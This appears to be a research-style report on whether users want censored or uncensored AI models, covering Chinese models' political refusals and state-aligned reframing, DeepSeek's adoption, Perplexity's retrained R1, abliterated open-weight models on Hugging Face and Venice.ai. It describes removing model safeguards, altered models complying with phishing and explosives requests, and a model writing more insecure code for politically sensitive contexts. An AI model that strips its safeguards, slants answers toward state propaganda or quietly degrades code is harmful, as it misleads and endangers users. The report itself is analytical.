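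The models were especially likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise others in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. This resembles older findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated some criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together.

American models were also more cautious about China, refusing 22.9% of requests set there but none set in a foreign democracy. So a Canadian activist would sometimes find a Chinese model less useful than an American one, even for purely Canadian politics.

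An audit that counted only refusals would miss part of the effect. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measures refusals separately from answers that take the state's side, and finds that models can stop refusing while still reframing the subject. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, for instance by sending the user to official channels.

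In April 2026, a CEIAS researcher tested whether Chinese models used official political language in answers about other countries. The researcher asked four models on the marketplace OpenRouter the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi soon turned to the Chinese Communist Party's leadership and its commitment to peace. Taiwan was a special case. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first stated that Taiwan is part of China.

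The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found that the language of the question made a large difference. The table shows that result alongside those from CEIAS. The two measures aren't comparable, but both show a clear difference between languages.

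| Audit and model | What it measured | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreement with party talking points | 7% | 26% |
| CEIAS, Kimi K2.5 | Answers on ten sensitive topics in which China displaced the country asked about | 41% | 83% |
| CEIAS, DeepSeek V3.2 | Same | 35% | 75% |
| CEIAS, Zhipu's GLM-5 | Same | 8% | 62% |
| CEIAS, Qwen 3.5 | Same | about 14% | about 14% |

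Part of the language effect isn't specific to Chinese companies. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models spoke more favourably of China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. A likely cause is that the models' training data includes text from state media.

Both audits in the table warrant some caution. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance. CEIAS had Claude score the answers and asked each question only once, and OpenRouter's hosts may have added their own instructions. But the academic studies also found restrictions, so the broad result doesn't depend on either organisation.

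### Users in China

Doubao (made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance), Qwen and DeepSeek all have very large audiences in China. But China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, and registered rivals follow the same content rules, so these assistants' popularity doesn't show whether people like those rules. A company that builds on someone else's model must use a registered one, so it can't offer the public an unregistered foreign model under a Chinese name.

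The number of people who use a VPN to reach ChatGPT would be slightly more informative, but it would include people who want a better model as well as those who want franker answers. People who stay with Doubao may only be avoiding the trouble and legal risk of using a VPN.

Zhipu's accounts have the same limitation. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, a day before MiniMax. Its prospectus reported revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) for 2024 and a loss of 2.96 billion yuan. In the first half of 2025, it took in 191 million yuan and lost 2.36 billion. About 85% of the revenue in those six months came from installing models on customers' own systems, mostly for organisations in China.

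A Chinese bank that offers customers an assistant needs a registered model, so compliance is part of what Zhipu sells. But the law creates that demand, and the bank might buy something else if it could. The losses don't show that the rules are bad for business either, since developers of large models usually lose money in their early years. DeepSeek's results would be the most interesting, but the company is private and publishes no accounts.

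### DeepSeek's foreign consumers

Outside China, people could choose between DeepSeek and American assistants. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which shocked investors so much that the chipmaker Nvidia lost more value in one day than any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI. People downloaded the app even though news outlets widely reported in the same weeks that it would not discuss Tiananmen.

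R1 was free, and it worked through problems step by step, a feature OpenAI then offered mainly to paying customers. Curiosity about a Chinese rival to ChatGPT must also have attracted many people. The surge therefore shows that the restrictions didn't keep people from trying the app, but not what users thought of them.

The app's downloads fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls*, a summary of an East Asia Forum article. That is 59% below the half-year average for 2025. Downloads measure new installations, though, and a drop was almost inevitable after such a launch.

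Active-user figures are better evidence of a decline in the United States. Similarweb estimates reported in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* show DeepSeek's American monthly active app users falling by 23% in a year, while ChatGPT's rose by 87% and Claude's by 349%. But Microsoft's 365 Copilot, which is not subject to Chinese content rules, lost 31%, so an assistant can lose users for other reasons. OpenAI had also given free users a reasoning model by the end of January 2025, which removed one of DeepSeek's main advantages.

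DeepSeek's share of worldwide web visits was steadier, at 3.4% in September 2026. It may have gained users elsewhere while losing Americans. But a worldwide count can include people in China, so the steadier share doesn't prove that users outside China stayed.

Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, according to the Free Press Journal. Officials have often cited data security, which is a separate concern from how DeepSeek answers political questions. Estonia's foreign intelligence service objected to the answers themselves, saying in its 2026 report that DeepSeek concealed important information about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda. Such warnings might discourage ordinary users too, but a ban on official devices affects few of them directly.

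### Developers and business customers

Chinese models have done much better with developers who download weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used Hugging Face's complete download history and counted at most one download per user, model and day, which makes its figures more reliable than the public counts. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%. Across models of all ages, the United States was still far ahead, with 27.5% to China's 6.3%.

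A country's share of downloads is hard to interpret because many people publish altered copies of other developers' models. One group, lmstudio-community, repackages models for use on personal computers and had 16.4% of recent downloads. The country figures count each copy under its publisher's country, so they can leave out some use of both Chinese and American models. Download counts also don't show whether anyone used or paid for a model.

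Some American companies say they use Chinese models. Character.AI runs partly on DeepSeek's, and Perplexity built R1 into its search service. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company's customer service assistant relied heavily on Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap. Guests asking about refunds are unlikely to bring up Taiwan, so the state content rules have little effect on Airbnb's use of Qwen.

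Large companies are more cautious. Most buy directly from American providers or through American cloud platforms, where Chinese models are much less common, according to The Free Press Journal. CTGT's founder told Semafor that financial firms hesitate partly because they fear a model would inherit censorship, which might affect, for example, how it describes the risks in China's property market. This is one of the few reports of businesses objecting to the political restrictions, but it comes from a company that sells an alternative.

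Being less censored in English hasn't been enough to make a Chinese model popular. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, but a month after release it had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. R1's extraordinary publicity and OpenAI's reputation could easily explain these gaps.

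### Price and quality

Chinese models haven't always been cheaper for the same work, though price is the most obvious reason to choose one. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level of performance. The best American models also solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks.

DeepSeek had become more competitive on price by the spring of 2026. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and a similar price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost across all seven ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

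The result varied because of the prices. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and set different rates for what the model reads and what it writes.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text read | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored text read again | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text written | $3.48 | $4.50 |

If each model read a million new tokens and wrote a million, the bills would be almost equal, at $5.22 and $5.25. DeepSeek's model is cheaper for work that involves more writing or reuses stored text, as programming tools often do when they work on one set of files. With a million stored tokens, 50,000 new ones and 50,000 written, DeepSeek's model would cost about $0.28 and OpenAI's $0.34. One model may also need more tokens than the other to finish the same job.

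Quality was still a reason to choose an American model. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. On a private test of moving software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro came closer to the leaders. CAISI's comparison is more convincing because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

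The gap has since narrowed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* quotes an expert who called it an attempt to escape the image of Chinese models as "a cheap alternative". If K3 and its successors are priced close to American models, their sales will be better evidence of how much foreign customers mind the political restrictions.

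Open weights are an advantage in themselves, because a company can run the model on its own machines, keep its data private and retrain the model for a particular task. This advantage may not last. Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed before announcing that Qwen-3.8 would be open, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. If a Chinese developer stopped publishing its weights and foreign companies then left, it would probably mean they had valued the openness more than anything the model said.

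### Perplexity's retrained version of R1

In February 2025, Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 named after the year of American independence. It differed from the original mainly in answering political questions that R1 avoided. If the restrictions deterred many foreign developers, R1 1776 should have taken over much of R1's use.

The download data suggest that it didn't. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that R1 had 2.8% of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. R1 1776 wasn't among the ten most downloaded, the last of which had 0.8%, so its share was less than a third of R1's.

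Comparing downloads was somewhat unfair to R1 1776, which appeared about a month after the original, when much of the excitement had passed and some developers had already set up R1. Download counts also exclude people who used it through Perplexity's service. Developers who wanted fewer restrictions could also choose versions that others had retrained. Anyone who wanted R1 for mathematics or programming had no reason to switch, even if they disapproved of Chinese censorship.

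Perplexity thought it worth paying to retrain the model to remove restrictions that its customers, who ask a search engine about news and history, would often have run into. According to *DeepSeek for healthcare*, it kept some details of its method private because DeepSeek might have tried to counter it. Airbnb would have had much less to gain from the same work because its customers ask about bookings.

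### Do foreign users not mind, or not notice?

This evidence could mean that most foreign users don't mind the political restrictions. The press had reported on them from the start, yet developers kept downloading DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. When a free version without the restrictions became available, it didn't displace the original.

The other reading is that foreign users would mind the restrictions but rarely encounter them. All four models clearly answered CEIAS's questions about food, geography, history and most economic and technological subjects, except when the questions concerned Taiwan. Suppose a programmer sends 30 requests a day, one request in 1,000 touches a restricted subject, and the model avoids a third of those. She would notice a problem about once every 100 days. Even someone who strongly objected to censorship might keep using such a model if it saved her money.

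The restrictions can affect programming in ways that are hard to notice. According to CEIAS, the security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Politically sensitive details in the request, such as that the software was for use in Tibet, made severe flaws up to 50% more likely. Few programmers mention Tibet, and those who do may not connect a security flaw with politics.

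The second reading fits developers better. Perplexity and the hesitant financial firms had reason to expect trouble from the restrictions and responded to them, whereas Airbnb had little reason to care. The first reading is harder to reject for consumers, because people ask an app all kinds of questions and many had read about the censorship before they installed it. But DeepSeek's American audience has shrunk, and nobody has established how many users left because of its answers.

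Chinese developers may expect foreign customers to object to the state's content restrictions. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found a division between Chinese models aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic ones. Companies might relax the restrictions abroad to please customers, or only because Chinese regulators pay less attention to answers in other languages.

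A company that hosts models could test the two readings by giving half its customers R1 and the other half R1 1776, without saying which. If programmers stayed equally often in both groups but people who asked about politics left R1 sooner, the restrictions would matter only to customers who encountered them. The company could then tell everyone which model they had been using. If many programmers then asked to switch from R1, they would have used it more because they didn't know about the restrictions than because they didn't care.

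## Uncensored versions of open-weight models

Perplexity altered DeepSeek's R1 so that it would discuss Chinese politics. Most alterations are broader, meant to stop a model from refusing requests that nearly every large developer restricts, such as those for explicit fiction or hacking help. The original and altered versions are usually both free, so choosing the altered one is fairly direct evidence that a user prefers fewer refusals. It is much harder to establish how many people make that choice.

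### How many altered models there are

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025, it had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, out of more than two million models on the site. "Roleplay" was also a search term, so the total probably includes some models made for fiction that still refuse many requests.

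To test whether such models were in fact uncensored, the researcher put 50 requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The requests concerned fraud, misinformation and stereotypes, among other things, and the researcher used GPT-5 to judge whether each model complied fully or partly. In a sample of 300 answers, GPT-5's judgments about compliance differed from the researcher's only once. The average compliance rate was 80.0% for the modified models and 19.2% for the unmodified ones. The gap was especially wide for harmful instructions such as phishing scripts, where compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%, and narrowest for requests involving bias.

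Unlike Truth Search, these models therefore differ from mainstream ones in the way they advertise, but they still failed to comply with one request in five. Some requests tested whether models followed Chinese rules on subjects such as social stability, so a model could count as complying with an unsafe request by discussing something that is legal elsewhere.

Repository counts exaggerate the variety of uncensored models because many repositories hold compressed copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the security firm 10a Labs, counts 3,471 models altered to remove refusals and 8,164 copies compressed to run on home computers between January 2024 and early March 2026. Altering and compressing models are mostly done by different people. At least 1,055 accounts published altered models, and 61% of them published just one. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies.

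WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Much of this growth came because the models became easier to make. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new altered models a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Growth had been slowing in the months before the tool appeared, so the later surge is weak evidence that more people want these models.

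### Downloads compared with those of ordinary models

The 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting 837 repositories with no available figure. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted 2.2 billion downloads across Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, so altered language models made up roughly 2%. The percentage is approximate because the two studies counted downloads differently and the larger total includes image generators and other kinds of model.

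*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure. It identified 11,598 uncensored models and reported that one had more than 19 million downloads. That model is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released without moderation. It fits the paper's definition, which covers any model without safeguards, but nobody had altered it. Developers often fine-tune such models to make their own, so its popularity doesn't show demand for an assistant that never refuses.

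A few accounts receive most of the downloads of altered models. In the *Future Internet* study, the top five accounts had 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%, while the other 1,283 averaged fewer than 5,000 downloads each. (The abstract gives the 60% figure for the top 5% of providers, which appears to be a mistake, since 5% would be about 65 accounts and the top 20 alone had 85.8%.) Such concentration is normal on Hugging Face, where 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

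Download counts also don't measure the number of users. Some downloads are repeats, as described earlier, and others are made by automated software. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of a popular program for running models, which downloads a small, old model whenever its automatic tests run. A hobbyist who tries ten uncensored models and keeps one adds ten downloads.

The models are free, so a download isn't a sale. At one cent each, the 43.1 million downloads would have earned the 1,303 accounts a total of about $431,000 over several years.

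### Who uses them, and for what

Developers of open-weight models can't see what people ask the copies they run on their own computers. Information about users comes from their own statements and the applications programmers have built.

WYSU reports that several people on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, says such models also help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. A counterterrorism researcher suggests that police could use them to simulate attacks. Other uses are dangerous. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an uncensored model about explosives for an attack on a building, and a member of a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls.

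Some people object to the refusals themselves. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing them, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may say, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He compares a language model to a search engine, which criminals also use.

Privacy is another common reason. It explains why people run a model at home, but not why they choose an altered one, since the original is just as private on the same machine. The altered version may even be worse. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that removing refusals can measurably degrade a model, especially a very large one, although the research mentioned in the opening section found little loss.

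The applications give a rough idea of how common each purpose is. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. The rest included erotic roleplay, storytelling and coding tools. The firm classified 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud or similar ends, and the other 75% as ambiguous.

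These are shares of projects rather than people, so an abandoned fraud tool counts as much as a chatbot with thousands of users. Most of the projects are tiny. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", or an average of roughly seven each.

Lin and colleagues searched directories of AI websites and found 52 that ran on uncensored models. They describe the services as malicious, but their four categories of cybercriminal activity include erotic roleplay and erotic storytelling alongside hacking and malware. Some of the roleplay involved children, which is a serious crime in many countries. Erotica about adults is mostly legal, and some companion apps openly sell much the same product.

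The people who build these applications seem to care a lot about how easy a model is to install. Thirty percent of the GitHub projects use one family of altered models, mainly because a popular program for running models at home includes it in its standard catalogue. The number of new projects began to climb in mid-2025, several months before the surge in altered models, so programmers evidently already had enough models to choose from.

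### Venice.ai's users and income

The best-known company selling access to uncensored models is Venice.ai, which Jesse Proudman and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees founded in 2024. Venice offers more than 200 models, stores conversations on the user's device instead of its own servers and omits many of the content filters its competitors use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). It still has some safeguards against illegal activity.

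In July 2026, Venice said it had more than 3.5 million registered users and had become profitable in the first quarter. The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026) puts its run rate at over $70 million. That would be more than Character.AI and Talkie together were earning in 2025, though Venice has a far smaller audience and about 45 employees.

Venice is a private company, and these figures come from its own claims or press reports, not audited accounts. The number of users is the least certain. Open Source For You reports more than 3 million "active users" but also just over 850,000 unique website visitors, without saying what period that covers. Venice's July count was of registered users, so the 3 million are probably registrations too, and would include people who signed up and never returned. The number of visitors may be closer to the number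 of people who actually use Venice, although it leaves out anyone who uses only the phone app or the API.

Venice's cryptocurrency is a further reason for caution, because some people may have registered out of interest in the token, with little intention of talking to the assistant. On the day the token launched in January 2025, its total supply was worth about $1.65 billion on paper, according to Cointelegraph's *Venice AI token that gives private access to DeepSeek hits $1.6B*. Developers can lock up tokens to reserve computing capacity instead of paying for each use.

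The billion-dollar valuation is also hard to reproduce. Investors paid $65 million for 8.98% of the company, which implies a valuation of about $724 million. They also received 1.5 million tokens and the right to buy another 5 million, so they presumably paid less than $65 million for the shares alone, which would make the implied valuation even lower.

Venice doesn't charge extra for fewer refusals. CostBench's *All Venice AI Plans & Pricing* lists paid plans at $18, $68 and $200 a month, while OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus* lists ChatGPT Plus at $20. For developers, Venice's own uncensored model is the cheapest it sells, at $0.20 per million tokens read and $0.90 per million written, according to the price tracker ModelCompare (2026), which lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Venice at $6.25 and $37.50. Venice built its model from one with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, so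 low running costs probably explain most of the difference. Still, Venice could charge more if many customers badly wanted a model without refusals and could get it nowhere else.

These prices suggest that the $70 million comes from a mixture of $18 subscriptions, more expensive plans and sales of other companies' models. Venice says it processes 1.3 trillion tokens a month. If its uncensored model produced all of them at $0.90 per million, the income would be about $14 million a year, a fifth of the run rate. Earning the whole $70 million from $18 subscriptions would require about 324,000 subscribers, or 38% of the website's visitors, which is hard to believe for a service with a free plan.

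That mixture makes Venice a poor test of demand for uncensored answers. It resells models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a customer who uses it to reach Claude anonymously still gets Claude's refusals. Voorhees presents surveillance as the industry's defining risk, and Proudman stresses that people now ask chatbots about their health, legal problems and relationships. Someone with a medical question might pay for privacy and never notice the missing filters. Proudman also wants people to have Venice on their phones alongside ChatGPT and Claude, so he expects customers to use several assistants. Venice could clear up much of this by publishing how its revenue divides between its uncensored models and the mainstream ones.

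Other services appear to be much smaller. One that Lin and colleagues identified reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If every user had paid, it would have earned about $3.4 million a year.

### Why wide use need not produce profit

Venice paid the creator of a popular family of altered models to make a version of a Mistral model. Hobbyists then published 73 compressed copies of it on Hugging Face. Competitors could immediately offer the model Venice had paid for, and Venice's own customers could run it at home for free.

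Each participant in this chain has different costs and a different chance of earning them back.

| Participant | Main cost | Possible income |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer, such as Alibaba or Mistral | Training the model | Its own paid services, but nothing from free copies |
| Person who removes the refusals | Some computing time | An occasional commission, as from Venice |
| Person who compresses and republishes | Computing time | Nothing per download |
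| Hosted service | Computers, staff and marketing | Subscriptions and charges per token |
| Home user | A graphics card or a good laptop | None |

Entering this market is cheap, so competition limits what a host can charge for the model itself (see the theory section). A host can still charge for computing, an easy app, a promise of privacy or a well-known name, and Venice sells all four. Removing refusals may attract customers even if they are paying for these other things.

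People who run altered models at home don't generate AI revenue for any company, however much they value the models. The most common size among altered models is about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range graphics card, so the company that gains most from a home user may be the one that sold the card.

The original developers could in principle use their licences to claim a share. At least 25.5% of the open models behind the websites that Lin and colleagues studied were used in ways that broke their licences. But a developer would have to find the website and enforce the licence, and might prefer not to advertise its connection with the product.

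### Pressure from hosts, payment companies and governments

Hugging Face doesn't screen uncensored models before publication and acts only when users report them, according to Lin and colleagues. Removing a model would achieve little once others had copied it. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of all those the firm counted, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The firm doesn't say whether the site or the account's owner removed them. Losing such an account inconveniences people who relied on it, but other accounts often hold copies of the same models.

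Campaigners have so far pressed Hugging Face harder over images than over text. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) monitored requests to image tools on the site and found that 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. If the site responds with stricter checks on everything it hosts, text models could be restricted too.

Payment companies have no power over a free download, but a hosted service that depends on monthly subscriptions would lose its income immediately if they stopped processing its payments. Venice is somewhat less exposed because developers can obtain capacity with its cryptocurrency.

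Members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026. Afterward, Representative Andy Ogles spoke of software available on "kind of the black market", but WYSU points out that people get these models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public websites. China goes further and regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese model library.

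A law restricting these models would probably affect companies more than hobbyists. Venice, which has an address, investors and staff, is easier to regulate than a person who already has a model on a laptop and can run it without contacting anyone. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available even if the main platforms remove abliterated models. Strict rules could therefore shrink the commercial market while much of the use continues.

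### Whether more permissive originals would reduce demand

If refusals drive people to altered models, people should have less reason to switch when the original models refuse less. Mainstream developers could most easily win back fiction writers and people whose harmless questions were refused by mistake. They would not want to serve someone planning a fraud, and they could hardly satisfy Weidmann, who objects to developers having any power to decide what a model refuses.

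The evidence from existing models is mixed. One unmodified DeepSeek model in the *Future Internet* test complied with 39% of the unsafe requests, more than twice the rate of any other unmodified model. Someone still made an uncensored version of it, which complied with more. But one person can alter a model with little effort, so the version's existence is almost no evidence of how many others wanted it.

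Alibaba's unmodified Qwen models answered even fewer of the unsafe requests than Meta's Llama did, and Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. 10a Labs concludes that people choose Qwen mainly because it is widely available. Qwen was also becoming more popular in general, and its detailed documentation makes it easy to modify, so the rise may not be a reaction to strict refusals.

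A fairer test would compare downloads of each original model and its altered version over the same months. If people who download a permissive original are less likely to want the altered version than people who download a strict one, people probably choose altered versions to avoid refusals. The best comparison would come from a developer that published a strict and a permissive version of the same model on the same day. Hugging Face could then use its download records to measure how much the permissive release reduced downloads of altered copies.
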